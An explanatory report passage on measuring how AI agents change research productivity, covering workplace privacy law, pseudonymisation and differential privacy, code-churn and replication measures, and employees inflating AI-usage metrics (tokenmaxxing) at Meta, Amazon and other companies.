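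Two other GDPR articles are directly relevant to joined records. Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and systematic monitoring of employees is a standard example. The assessment has to describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and set out how the company will reduce the risks. Article 22 restricts decisions made by software alone that significantly affect someone, such as a dismissal. Having a manager sign the decision doesn't necessarily take it outside Article 22. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies on it heavily.

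The EU AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if employers use them to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, or to make decisions about promotion or dismissal. An ordinary database join probably isn't an AI system, but a model that reads transcripts and rates individual researchers could well count as high-risk. Employers that use a high-risk system must assign people to oversee it and must inform workers and their representatives beforehand. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a company should check the amended text before relying on either date. The act has also banned the use of AI to infer emotions at work since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons.

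Under section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, a body that employees elect, before it introduces technology designed to monitor behaviour or performance. German courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so the rule can cover a usage log kept only for billing. If the employer and the council can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. These rights exist only where employees have elected a council.

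Britain kept most of the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU. In its 2023 guidance on monitoring workers, the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, advises employers to tell workers what they monitor and why, and to choose the least intrusive method that achieves the purpose. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the restrictions on automated decisions, but people can still contest such a decision and ask for a human to review it.

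California's main privacy law has fully covered employees' data since January 2023. OpenAI's staff policy lists the resulting rights to see, correct and delete personal information. From 1 January 2027, newer state regulations will require employers to notify people before using technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in decisions about pay, promotion or dismissal, and in many cases to let them opt out. California doesn't give employees anything like a German works council's power to block a system.

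### What each safeguard costs the analysis

| Safeguard | What it protects | Cost to the analysis | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymisation with a separate key-holder | Names | Very low | Colleagues can recognise people from their work |
| Minimum group size | Individuals in published tables | Small groups disappear | Subtraction can recover hidden figures |
| Machine-written summaries | The wording of transcripts | Hard to check, and sometimes impossible to join | Summaries can include private details |
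| Differential privacy | Each person's contribution to a published figure | Noise, which is severe in small groups | Doesn't protect the underlying records |

Pseudonymisation is almost always worth doing because it limits the analysis so little. If each person keeps the same code from month to month, an analyst can still link sessions to experiments and compare people with their own past. Whoever holds the key that matches codes to names should work outside research management, in the privacy team or at another organisation. Each study should also use its own codes, so that nobody can combine tables from different studies without permission.

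Minimum group sizes lose more information. With a minimum of ten, the invented laboratory would have to remove two of the four groups from July's table, the heavy users with small compute budgets and the light users with large ones, because each has only five people. The analyst would be left with heavy users who have large budgets and light users who have small ones, and couldn't tell whether AI or compute explained the difference between them. Readers could still work out the hidden figures if the laboratory published the totals. All heavy users completed 240 experiments and those with large budgets completed 210, so those with small budgets completed 30.

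Machine-written summaries let a company study transcripts without having people read them. Anthropic introduced one such tool, Clio, in 2024 to study customers' conversations. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, discards groups that are too small, and has a model describe the rest. Anthropic used what it calls a "privacy-preserving analysis tool" on 200,000 transcripts of its own staff's coding sessions and found that 48.9% of the security team's use was for understanding code. Such a figure reveals little about any one person in a large team, but in a team of three it would come close to describing individuals.

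A description of a group of sessions can't be linked to a particular experiment, so the laboratory could instead have a model label each session with its research phase, estimated length and outcome, and store the labels under the session number without the transcript. However, people need to read some transcripts to check the model's judgements. As a compromise, the laboratory could keep the transcripts for a limited time, ask permission to read a random sample, and use reviewers who have no say over anyone's pay. It can then delete the transcripts but keep the session numbers until the next core training run, since changes are often accepted months after the sessions that led to them.

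Differential privacy is the only one of the four with a mathematical guarantee. It adds random noise to a figure so that the published result would be almost as likely without any one person's data. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of records that differ by one person, $M$ the method that adds the noise, and $S$ any set of possible results. Then

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

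Smaller values of the privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ give stronger protection. At $\varepsilon = 1$, including a person's data can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely.

Suppose a laboratory wants to publish the number of experiments completed each month. It first caps each person's count at 20, so that adding or removing one person changes the total by at most 20. It then draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero, whose scale is the cap divided by $\varepsilon$:

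$$\text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{2} \times \frac{20}{1} \approx 28$$

The noise is the same size however many people the total covers, so it matters much less for large totals.

| Monthly total | Experiments | Noise as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy AI users with small compute budgets | 30 | 94% |
| One team | 80 | 35% |
| The whole invented laboratory | 360 | 8% |
| A much larger company | 4,000 | 0.7% |

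A company could publish a very accurate total, but the noise added to protect staff would make the figures for small groups unreliable, and an analyst needs those figures to separate the effects of AI and compute.

Repeated publication weakens the guarantee because the privacy parameters of 12 monthly totals add up to 12. To keep the whole year at 1, the laboratory would have to use 1/12 each month, which raises the standard deviation to about 339, or 8.5% of a monthly total of 4,000. Publishing one annual total would be much more accurate. With a cap of 240 experiments per person, the standard deviation would again be about 339, but that is only 0.7% of an annual total of 48,000.

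The cap can also hide an acceleration. If agents let a researcher run 35 experiments a month instead of 18, the capped count rises only to 20. Spending on AI is even harder to protect, because a few people account for so much of it. Capping each person at OpenAI's 90th percentile for October, $23,000 a day, would require noise with a standard deviation of about $32,500, as much as 14 median researchers spend. A lower cap would reduce the noise but discard much of the heaviest users' spending.

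### Consent, voice and the public interest

Employees can't easily refuse consent when the people asking for it decide their pay. For this reason, European regulators rarely accept consent as a lawful basis for monitoring staff.

Giving staff real freedom to refuse would also bias the results. Suppose ten of the invented laboratory's 20 light users opt out, including all five with large compute budgets. The ten who opt out averaged 8 completed experiments in July, while the ten who remain averaged 4. Heavy users averaged 12, so their measured average rises from 2.0 to 3.0 times that of light users, although nobody's work has changed. The laboratory could partly check for this by comparing the participants' average with the average for all staff.

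But the public has an interest in knowing how fast AI research is moving. Chan and colleagues argue that policymakers need such data to decide what companies should have to report and whether to require a minimum of human involvement in research. One of their proposed measures would use AI to categorise the activities on researchers' screens, which is uncomfortably similar to what Meta's employees objected to. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the privacy concern and suggest reporting only the mean and median across all researchers. For more sensitive measures, they suggest limiting access to auditors or key government officials, or giving governments totals for the whole industry.

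Much of this conflict is avoidable because the public needs company-wide totals, which noise and minimum group sizes affect least. Only the few analysts who correct those totals for differences in compute and AI use need the detailed table. Chan and colleagues point out that continuous monitoring isn't socially acceptable for people but is feasible for AI agents. A company could log its agents' actions in full and restrict access to what researchers typed, although the actions will often reveal what the researchers asked for.

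Protecting staff privacy sometimes serves the public interest. Employees who disagree with a company's safety decisions are one of the few ways outsiders learn about them, so a log that discourages dissent could leave the public knowing less. But a company could cite staff privacy to withhold figures that are merely embarrassing. An outside auditor with access to the pseudonymised table could check whether the privacy concern is real.

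Staff are more likely to accept the table if they help write its rules. According to RTÉ's analysis of the Meta dispute, workers can push back by using their legal rights together, which is more realistic than expecting individuals to refuse. In the invented laboratory, elected representatives could negotiate a written agreement that bans using joined records in appraisals, discipline and model training, and sets a date for deleting them. The representatives should also be able to see who has opened the table, since the ban is hard to enforce if only management can check.

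## Checking whether AI-assisted work lasts

The invented laboratory's joined table counts an experiment once a researcher records a verdict, and keeps counting it even if the verdict later proves wrong. In July, heavy AI users completed 12 experiments each and light users completed 6. If the heavy users did more partly by checking less, someone will have to repeat some of their extra experiments, and colleagues may waste months building on others. The laboratory can find out whether this happened by following each piece of work for a while after counting it. Software companies already do this with code, so most of the established measures and evidence come from software.

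### Four measures from software

Code churn is the share of new code that people or agents rewrite or delete soon after merging it. With a 30-day window,

$$\text{churn} = \frac{\text{lines merged in a month and rewritten or deleted within 30 days}}{\text{all lines merged in that month}}$$

Git's "blame" command lists the commit that last changed each line of a file. If researcher 17 merged 1,000 lines on 3 March and Git still attributes 850 of them to that commit on 2 April, churn is 15%. The analyst has to leave out moved files and automatic reformatting, which otherwise look like rewriting.

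The revert rate counts whole changes instead of lines:

$$\text{revert rate} = \frac{\text{merged changes that someone later undoes}}{\text{all merged changes}}$$

Git's revert command writes a message identifying the commit it undoes, so reverts made this way are easy to find. But people also undo changes by hand, or leave a faulty change in place and merge a repair later. An analyst can find some of these manual reversals and repairs through bug reports that identify the change responsible.

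The other two measures concern deployments, in which new code goes live for the people who use it. In a laboratory, this might be a new version of the training software that everyone's experiments run on. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), from a research programme at Google Cloud, counts a deployment as failed if it needs immediate intervention, such as a rollback or an urgent fix:

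$$\text{change failure rate} = \frac{\text{deployments that need immediate intervention}}{\text{all deployments}}$$

$$\text{time to restore service} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\text{time service } i \text{ recovered} - \text{time it failed}\right)$$

The deployment log gives the number of deployments, and the incident log has to record when each failure began and ended and which deployment caused it. Suppose the invented laboratory deploys 50 times in a month and four deployments fail, causing outages of 1, 1, 2 and 20 hours. Its change failure rate is 8%. The mean time to restore service is 6 hours but the median is 1.5, so the laboratory should publish both. In DORA's 2025 survey, about 38% of respondents reported a change failure rate above 16%, and just over half said they usually restored service within a day.

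### Where these measures mislead

High churn is often healthy in research code. A researcher who writes three versions of a data-ordering script, tests them and deletes two has done the job properly, with a churn of about two thirds. Agents encourage this because they make extra versions easy to write. The laboratory should therefore calculate churn for its shared training code and exclude experimental folders.

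Low churn isn't always a good sign either. Useless code, such as the code for a dashboard that nobody opens, can survive for years because nobody bothers to delete it. A laboratory could check whether later experiments run the surviving code.

Some widely quoted churn figures come from companies that sell tools for analysing code. These figures are weak evidence of how AI affects churn. The companies' customers aren't a random sample of developers, definitions of churn differ, and figures showing that churn rose as AI spread have no comparison group. The companies also benefit if managers worry about code quality.

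Reverts pose a different problem because they lag behind merges. Suppose 10% of merged changes prove faulty and people revert each one two months after merging it. The invented laboratory merges 100 changes in June and 200 in August. In August it reverts June's 10 faulty changes. Dividing those 10 reverts by August's 200 merges gives a revert rate of 5%, half the true figure. The faster a laboratory's output grows, the better its code will seem. The analyst can avoid this by following each month's changes for the same number of days and leaving recent months blank until that period has passed. Even then, a rise in the 30-day revert rate might only mean that agents now find faults sooner.

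The work of dealing with failures can also grow while the failure rate stays the same. If 5% of deployments fail, going from 100 deployments a month to 800 raises the number of failures from 5 to 40. Companies should publish the number of failures as well as the rate.

### What happens when software teams adopt AI

DORA's 2024 survey found that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput (how much teams deliver and how quickly) and 7.2% more instability (deployments that fail or need unplanned repairs). In its survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025, greater AI adoption was associated with higher throughput, but still with more instability. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he wasn't surprised that throughput improved first, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and stability comes second.

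DORA looked for evidence that instability did less to worsen outcomes such as product performance and burnout where AI adoption was higher, and found none. Such a difference might be expected if AI helps teams repair faults quickly.

These are associations from a one-time survey in which people described their own teams. The measure of adoption combines how much people rely on AI, how often they turn to it when they meet a problem, and, oddly, how much they trust its output. Teams whose AI-written code works well will presumably trust AI more, which should make adoption look better for quality than it is. DORA found more instability anyway, which makes the result somewhat more convincing. But the result is mostly about chatbots and code completion, since 61% of respondents said they never used AI in agent mode.

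*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) has a stronger design because it follows actual code over time. It covers 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, most of them between August 2024 and March 2025. The researchers dated each project's adoption by the first commit that touched a Cursor settings file. They matched these projects with 1,380 others that hadn't adopted Cursor but had developed similarly over the previous six months.

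They then used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among adopters. If adopters went from 1,000 lines a month to 4,000 while similar projects went from 1,000 to 1,200, the method would attribute 2,800 of the 3,000 extra lines to Cursor.

A study by He and colleagues found that adopters of the tool added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but that this gain had disappeared after two months. Two increases lasted longer: warnings from static analysis, which checks code for likely faults without running it, rose by 30%, and code complexity rose by 41%. In a further statistical model, these accumulated problems appeared to slow later work. A laboratory that looked only at the first month would have concluded that the tool at least tripled output.

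The burst may instead have come from teams installing Cursor just as they were about to start a big piece of work. If so, it would have faded with or without Cursor. Matching on past activity can't account for such plans. But they explain the lasting complexity less well, since complexity rose even after He and colleagues allowed for how fast each project was developing.

I wouldn't apply the percentages to a frontier developer in late 2026, because the median project had three contributors and the models of that period were far weaker than current ones. But the timing is a good reason to keep measuring after the first month.

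In a study by Watanabe et al., maintainers accepted 83.8% of 567 pull requests generated by Claude Code. He et al. cite this result and point out that it leaves open what happens to the projects over the following months. Automated tests can be an even weaker check than maintainers' approval. METR (2025) gave early-2025 agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that worked as intended but was hard to use as it stood because of missing tests, poor formatting or generally low quality.

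### Longer code for the same function

AI-written code may also be longer than it needs to be, which would inflate any count of merged lines. METR's early-2025 trial, which randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, offers some evidence of this. Ten developers completed tasks of both kinds, and Kwa calculates that they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI (a wide 95% interval). Some of the extra lines may have been useful, such as additional tests.

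Applying the interval to Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code would leave a rise of between 3.1 and 6.6 times. Kwa uses a central estimate of 1.83, which he calls "sketchy", and gets a rise of 4.4 times. In his model, where AI speeds up routine code more than critical code, this lowers researcher uplift from roughly 2.3–2.7 to 1.8–2.1. On this reasoning, whether AI has doubled what Anthropic's researchers achieve depends a good deal on how wordy Claude's code is.

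Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than about a factor of two in the increase. Merged code per person was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI probably already wrote most of it, and then reached 5.8 and 8 times in the next two quarters. Newer models would have to write much wordier code than slightly older ones to explain that rise, and he has the impression that they don't. He adds that people who no longer have time to read their code may let it bloat.

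Anthropic could test this directly with a random sample of old changes that people wrote by hand. Current agents would write the same functions from the same descriptions, working in a copy of the code from before each change. Anthropic could then compare the lengths of the handwritten versions with those of the agents' versions that pass review.

### Measures for research results

Research needs its own measures, because a bug in an experiment often produces a slightly wrong number rather than a crash. The Decoder describes OpenAI case studies in which agents rebuilt scientific software. In a test on one donor's data, one rewritten genomics program was more accurate than the established tool and almost 60 times faster. But the agents couldn't reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct, and only a detailed calibration test revealed an error in another rewritten program.

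| Measure | Calculation | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid experiments | Completed experiments later found invalid ÷ all completed experiments | How hard people look for errors |
| Reruns | Experiments repeated because of a fault ÷ all completed experiments | Spare compute, which makes repeating easier |
| Failed replications | Internal replications that don't reproduce the result ÷ all internal replications | Chance, and which results people choose to repeat |
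| Removed changes | Accepted changes later taken out of the training recipe ÷ all accepted changes | Better methods that replace good ones |
| Survival | Share of results that still stand after 30 or 90 days | Everything above |

An experiment is invalid if a fault prevented it from answering its question. For example, the test questions may have leaked into the training data, or a script may have used slightly more data with the new data ordering than with the old one. Planned repeats with different random starting points don't count as reruns.

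All of this depends on people reporting their own mistakes, which is another reason to keep these rates out of performance appraisals.

Replications fail more often than the underlying results do. Suppose 80% of a laboratory's positive results are real, a replication confirms a real effect 80% of the time, and it wrongly confirms a false one 5% of the time. The share that fail is

$$0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.20 \times 0.95 = 0.35$$

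So 35% of replications fail although only 20% of the results are false. Researchers also tend to repeat results that are important or look suspicious, and neither kind is typical. Choosing some replications at random would give a fairer estimate of how many results are false.

The closest research equivalent of a revert is the removal of a change from the training recipe, which is the set of data, methods and settings for a core training run. Teams often remove a change because they have found something better, so the model registry should record the reason for each removal. If experiment 412's data ordering goes into the June run and a better one replaces it in the next run, experiment 412 was still a success. It would be a failure if the team trained a smaller model without experiment 412's ordering and found that nothing got worse. With only 12 to 18 accepted changes per half-year, though,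 the invented laboratory will have too few removals to compare heavy and light AI users.

Survival combines these events, but recent results haven't had time to fail. Suppose the laboratory has followed 1,000 results for 30 days, and researchers have overturned 50. Of the 950 that remain, only 400 are old enough for the laboratory to have followed them for 90 days, and researchers overturned another 20 of those. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients join a trial at different times, multiplies the survival rates of the two periods:

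$$S(90) = \left(1 - \frac{50}{1000}\right) \times \left(1 - \frac{20}{400}\right) = 0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 0.90$$

Subtracting all 70 overturned results from the 1,000 would give a survival rate of 93%, but only by treating the newer results as if they had already lasted 90 days.

All these measures can miss good ideas that someone rejected by mistake. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents received the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars' worth of AI use and computing, and six days. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some directions that they found impressive, but the agents quickly dropped these after tests on poor or synthetic data. In a laboratory's tracker, each dropped direction would appear as a completed experiment with a negative verdict,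 and nobody would have much reason to look at it again. Reviewers should therefore recheck some negative results too.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic says that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026, though they don't all agree. It expects Claude's code to be better within the year. These are informed opinions from people who read the code every day, but comparing how often each kind of code is reverted would give stronger evidence. People may keep the hardest changes for themselves, however, which could skew that comparison.

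Anthropic now has a Claude model review every proposed code change before it merges. The company tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site. Skilled engineers had written that code and missed those bugs. The reviewer's usefulness depends on how many false alarms it raises, since a reviewer that flagged every change would catch every bug.

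An automated reviewer also complicates comparisons over time. If it stopped a third of failed deployments, a change failure rate of 9% would fall to about 6% without any improvement in the code that people and agents submit. A laboratory should record when it introduces such a check and count both the faults the check catches and those it misses. The one-third figure may not hold for research code, because bugs that slightly distort an experiment are harder to notice than bugs that take down a chatbot.

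OpenAI's researchers are less satisfied. According to The Rundown AI, people the company interviewed for its November report criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) uses the term for low-quality AI-generated content, which in software includes code, documentation and bug reports. It analyses 1,154 Reddit and Hacker News posts in which developers discussed the problem. Such posts can help a laboratory decide which faults to look for, but not estimate how common they are, because people with complaints are more likely to post. Interviews may have the same bias to a lesser degree.

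OpenAI's work in mathematics has a better public record of what went wrong. On 6 October 2026, it released a collection of results from an internal model. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts after a sign error undermined one argument and work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen others, and more corrections followed later in the month. The error spread because some results depended on others, and errors can spread just as easily between experiments. A laboratory that records which experiments depend on which can identify all the affected work as soon as it finds an error. It should also record withdrawals separately from revisions, since a revised manuscript may have been right in every important respect.

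### Correcting the invented laboratory's ratio

Suppose the invented laboratory rechecks all of July's experiments and finds that 15% of the heavy users' and 8% of the light users' are invalid. The heavy users have 204 valid experiments out of 240, or 10.2 each, and the light users have about 110 out of 120, or 5.5 each. The ratio between them becomes

$$2.0 \times \frac{1 - 0.15}{1 - 0.08} \approx 1.85$$

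Heavy users' experiments are almost twice as likely to be invalid as the other group's, but accounting for this barely changes the ratio because most experiments in both groups are valid. Heavy users would lose their whole advantage only if 54% of their experiments were invalid.

Subtracting each invalid experiment once may be too lenient, because a wrong result can do more harm than no result. If finding and repairing an invalid experiment takes as much work as running another valid one, the laboratory should subtract it twice. That leaves 8.4 experiments per heavy user and about 5.0 per light user, a ratio of 1.67. The harm could be much greater if a wrong result reached a core training run.

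One month of data also leaves the correction uncertain. If July was typical, sampling error in the two invalid rates alone would put the corrected ratio between about 1.7 and 2.0. Rechecking every experiment would be expensive, so the laboratory would take random samples. It would need about 320 experiments from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 15% and 8%, and the light users take nearly three months to run that many.

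The sampling has to be random because errors are found only when somebody looks for them. Suppose the laboratory relied on colleagues to notice faults, and they noticed all of the faults in light users' work but only half of those in heavy users' work, perhaps because nobody had time to read so much agent-written code. The true invalid rate among heavy users would then be 30%, and the ratio about 1.5. Reviewers should recheck the sampled experiments without knowing how much AI was used in each.

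Most heavy users of agents also have large compute budgets, and larger experiments have more parts that can fail. The laboratory would have to compare researchers with similar budgets before concluding from heavy users' higher invalid rate that agents make research sloppier.

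## When staff are told to use AI

The invented laboratory ranked its researchers by agent running time in July, which assumes that they ran agents because their work called for it. That assumption fails once a company tells staff to use AI, or once staff suspect that managers are tracking their usage. The usage log then mixes useful work with use meant only to satisfy managers. An agent that spent the night on a real experiment leaves much the same entry as one left running to raise someone's total.

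This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) applies the law to AI use at Amazon. A token count is a passable sign of work until people can gain by raising it, and then some will raise it in whichever way takes the least effort. By spring 2026 this practice was common enough at large technology companies to have a name, tokenmaxxing.

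### Why employers push

Employers have decent reasons to push staff to use AI. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, disliked what he heard about Amazon but told Roytburg that most people won't try a new way of working without an incentive. DORA criticizes tokenmaxxing but grants that a leaderboard can encourage hesitant developers to experiment, and that teams can't benefit from tools they never adopt. IBM's *What is tokenmaxxing?* adds that wide experimentation can turn up valuable uses managers wouldn't have thought of.

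Learning to use an agent also takes up a researcher's time before it saves any. Suppose a researcher loses five days of work in the first month and then saves one day a month. It takes another five months to recover the lost time, so a researcher with a deadline in three months has good reason to wait, even if the company would gain from an early start.

These arguments weaken as adoption spreads. Meta told its engineers in September 2026 that agents already assisted with 93% of code changes, according to 龙 in *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*. At that level, few people still need encouragement to try the tools, so a target mostly affects how much they use them.

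Companies may push staff to use AI for reasons that have little to do with productivity. In *The Pulse*, Gergely reports that a long-serving Meta engineer told him Meta might have really created its leaderboard to generate records of coding work for training its next models. This is one person's guess, and padded sessions would make poor training data.

### Orders

Some companies directly pressure staff to use AI. Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, told employees that embracing AI was "a baseline expectation", according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*. Amazon wanted over 80% of its developers to use AI every week, according to Human Resources Director's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*. A Salesforce engineer told Gergely about a desktop widget that showed each person's AI spending beside the minimum the company expected, which was recently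 $100 a month on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor.

How much an order to use AI damages the data depends on what the order measures. Staff can meet Amazon's target by asking one trivial question a week, so the target could make the share of weekly users meaningless while barely changing the token total. Salesforce sets a minimum for spending, and developers there reportedly met it by asking agents to build things unrelated to their jobs.

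### Performance reviews

Meta went further than most. In November 2025 its head of people, Janelle Gale, announced that reviews would assess employees' "AI-driven impact" from 2026 (HR Grapevine, 2025). The policy was fully active by February, according to eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026). The announced criterion was impact rather than amount of use, but Meta's performance system also tracked token use, along with hundreds of other metrics, and some employees concluded that a high token count would earn a good rating.

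Meta's management gave staff mixed messages about token use. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, warned them in April 2026 that it was not a measure of impact. But he had also said publicly that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive, adding, "Keep doing it. No limit."

In September Meta told engineers that it "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact". Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* that a Meta spokesman called this a clarification, saying the company had always judged people by their contributions and had never used labels such as "AI Native" in reviews. Some employees remembered it differently, and the 26 who are suing over their layoffs allege that token dashboards played a part. This dispute hardly affects how far the usage data can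 be trusted, because people pad their use if they believe it counts.

### Leaderboards

An employee built Meta's best-known leaderboard, "Claudeonomics", without being asked. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) describes how it ranked more than 85,000 people by token use and gave the leaders titles such as "Token Legend". Together, the ranked employees used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user accounted for 281 billion, about 400 times the company average. The Decoder reports that some people left agents running for hours to pad their numbers. The leaderboard disappeared in April 2026, two days after the press reported on it. Meta said the employee had taken it down without a request from the company.

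Amazon's version, Kirorank, awarded badges for activity on the company's coding platform. Some staff set agents to needless tasks to climb the leaderboard, and Amazon closed it around the end of May 2026. The company said the dashboard had never been "a formal or approved tool", and announced internally that the project had achieved its aim of raising awareness. But Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff that the leaderboard had pushed up costs and that they shouldn't use AI just for the sake of it.

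These pressures can reinforce one another. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026) quotes an employee who began inflating their ranking after a manager told them in a performance review that they weren't using AI enough. Amazon says it neither requires teams to use AI nor treats individual use as a performance metric. But a manager whose team falls short of the 80% target has a reason to bring up an employee's AI use in a review.

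Most of this evidence comes from outside frontier AI research. Salesforce and Shopify are software companies. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft train large models, but the accounts of padding concern their much larger general workforces. OpenAI is the clearest case of a frontier developer with a leaderboard. Munis reports that OpenAI's top user used 210 billion tokens in one week of March 2026, an average of about 350,000 a second. That rate presumably comes from many agents rereading long conversations in parallel, and it isn't evidence of padding. But staff could see how they ranked, which is relevant when interpreting OpenAI's figures for its researchers' AI use.

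### What padding does to the records

Idle agents add running time, and needless sessions add tokens and log entries. A Microsoft engineer who admitted padding their AI use described several methods to Gergely: asking an agent questions that the documentation already answered, having it prototype features nobody planned to build, and using it for jobs that would have been much faster by hand. The last method is the hardest for an analyst to handle, because the session links to real work that AI slowed down.

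Padding can also distort the research record. Staff under pressure to merge more can ask an agent for trivial changes, such as renaming variables or splitting one fix into four. If the company tracks the share of code that AI writes, as Microsoft does, a researcher can write a fix by hand and have an agent retype and commit it. The log would then record human work as AI-written. Padding also makes work for colleagues. Lütke complained in September 2026 of "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that leave other people with more to review.

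How padding affects an estimate depends on who does it and what they pad. In this invented example, a laboratory has eight researchers with equal compute budgets and sets a target of 40 agent-workdays a month. Researchers A to D benefit from agents. Researchers E to H make equal genuine use of agents and get equal results, but some of them pad both their use and their experiment counts.

| Researcher | Genuine agent-workdays | Genuine experiments | Logged agent-workdays | Counted experiments |
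|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 41 | 4 |
| B | 20 | 7 | 40 | 7 |
| C | 30 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| D | 40 | 13 | 41 | 13 |
| E | 20 | 8 | 20 | 8 |
| F | 20 | 8 | 30 | 11 |
| G | 20 | 8 | 40 | 14 |
| H | 20 | 8 | 50 | 17 |

Among A to D, each genuine agent-workday goes with 0.3 more experiments. But the slope in the logged figures is exactly zero, so an analyst using them would conclude that agents make no difference. A and D both show 41 agent-workdays, for example, but A completed 4 experiments and D completed 13. Among E to H, the logged figures have a slope of 0.3, the same as the real benefit among A to D, but all of it comes from padding.

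Let $u$ be genuine use, $e$ the padding added to it, $y$ genuine output and $v$ the padding added to that. Then

$$\text{observed slope} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(u+e,\; y+v)}{\mathrm{Var}(u+e)}$$

where the covariance is positive if two quantities tend to be high together. For A to D, the people with the least output add the most padding, so the covariance of $e$ and $y$ is negative and cancels the real relationship. For E to H, genuine use and output don't vary at all, and the numerator is simply the covariance of the two kinds of padding.

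Light padding can even exaggerate a real benefit. If A to D had each made up only half of their shortfall, they would have logged 25, 30, 35 and 40 agent-workdays. The nine-experiment gap between A and D would then span 15 agent-workdays instead of 30, doubling the slope to 0.6. So an analyst who suspects padding can't assume the true effect is larger than the estimate.

In Amazon's October 2026 memo to its engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) calls token use, tool adoption and counts of code changes "deeply flawed", but says that measures of AI use "correlate well with the outputs that matter". That may well be true, but if those outputs include anything staff can inflate, some of the correlation could come from people who inflate both their AI use and those outputs.

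### Patterns that suggest padding

High use on its own is poor evidence. *Microsoft Tokenmaxxing King Spent $28,000 on AI in a Single Month* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Microsoft employee who spent an average of $1,000 a day over 28 days. The median OpenAI researcher used more than twice as much in October, $2,400 worth a day. Changes in the pattern of use are more informative, though each has an innocent explanation that the laboratory needs to check.

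| Pattern | Innocent explanation | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Use bunches just above a target | People reach the target with useful work | Compare the results of people just above and just below it |
| More agent time connects to no milestone | Lost identifiers, riskier research, or results still to come | Follow all sessions for the same period, then read a sample |
| Use jumps on the day a policy starts | A new tool arrived that day, or the policy brought in real users | Compare staff outside the policy, and look for a later rise in milestones |
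| Use rises before performance reviews and falls afterwards | A core training run has the same deadline | Compare teams with different review dates |

Bunching is the easiest to test in a small laboratory. Suppose ten of the 40 researchers finish the month within one agent-workday of the target, and nine of them are at or just above it. If people were equally likely to land on either side, at least nine would reach the target only about 1% of the time. The analyst should also compare the split with months before the target existed. The point where use bunches can also change from month to month. Developers at Salesforce, for example, reportedly look up their colleagues' spending and aim slightly above the average.

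Researchers always abandon some work, so the share of agent time not linked to any milestone needs a baseline. A rise from 30% before a policy to 45% after it would be suspicious if the method of linking records hadn't changed. But a low share doesn't prove honesty, because someone can attach an idle agent to a real experiment number.

Spending caps distort usage records in the opposite direction. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June 2026 that AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were limiting staff use, and *Meta从“催着用AI”变“管着用AI”，扎克伯格承认犯错* (张) reported that Meta plans token budgets and quotas for 2027. A researcher who could usefully run 60 agent-workdays but has a budget for 40 will log 40, and use will cluster just below the limit. Logged use can therefore fall even if people find AI just as helpful. A laboratory should keep the dates of every target, cap and review period alongside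 its usage data.

### Keeping the measure honest

The most promising remedy is to keep AI-use figures out of performance reviews, so that nobody gains by padding them. A promise to do this isn't enough. Amazon told staff that token statistics wouldn't affect their evaluations, but several employees told the Financial Times that managers were watching them anyway. According to NeuronFeed, Amazon then restricted the statistics so that only the employee and their manager could see them. This reduces competition between colleagues but leaves the figures with the person most likely to write the review. The group totals and separate key-holder that protect staff privacy would also keep individual figures away from managers.

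In its October memo, Amazon treats usage metrics as appropriate, with care, when engineers think about their careers, but doesn't say whether formal reviews use them (Tilo 2026, *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*). More helpfully, the memo tells people who use AI very little that if it doesn't help with their work, that is "a finding, not a failing", and asks them to document why. An engineer who believes this has less reason to leave an agent running overnight just to raise their usage figures, and the explanations would be useful research data.

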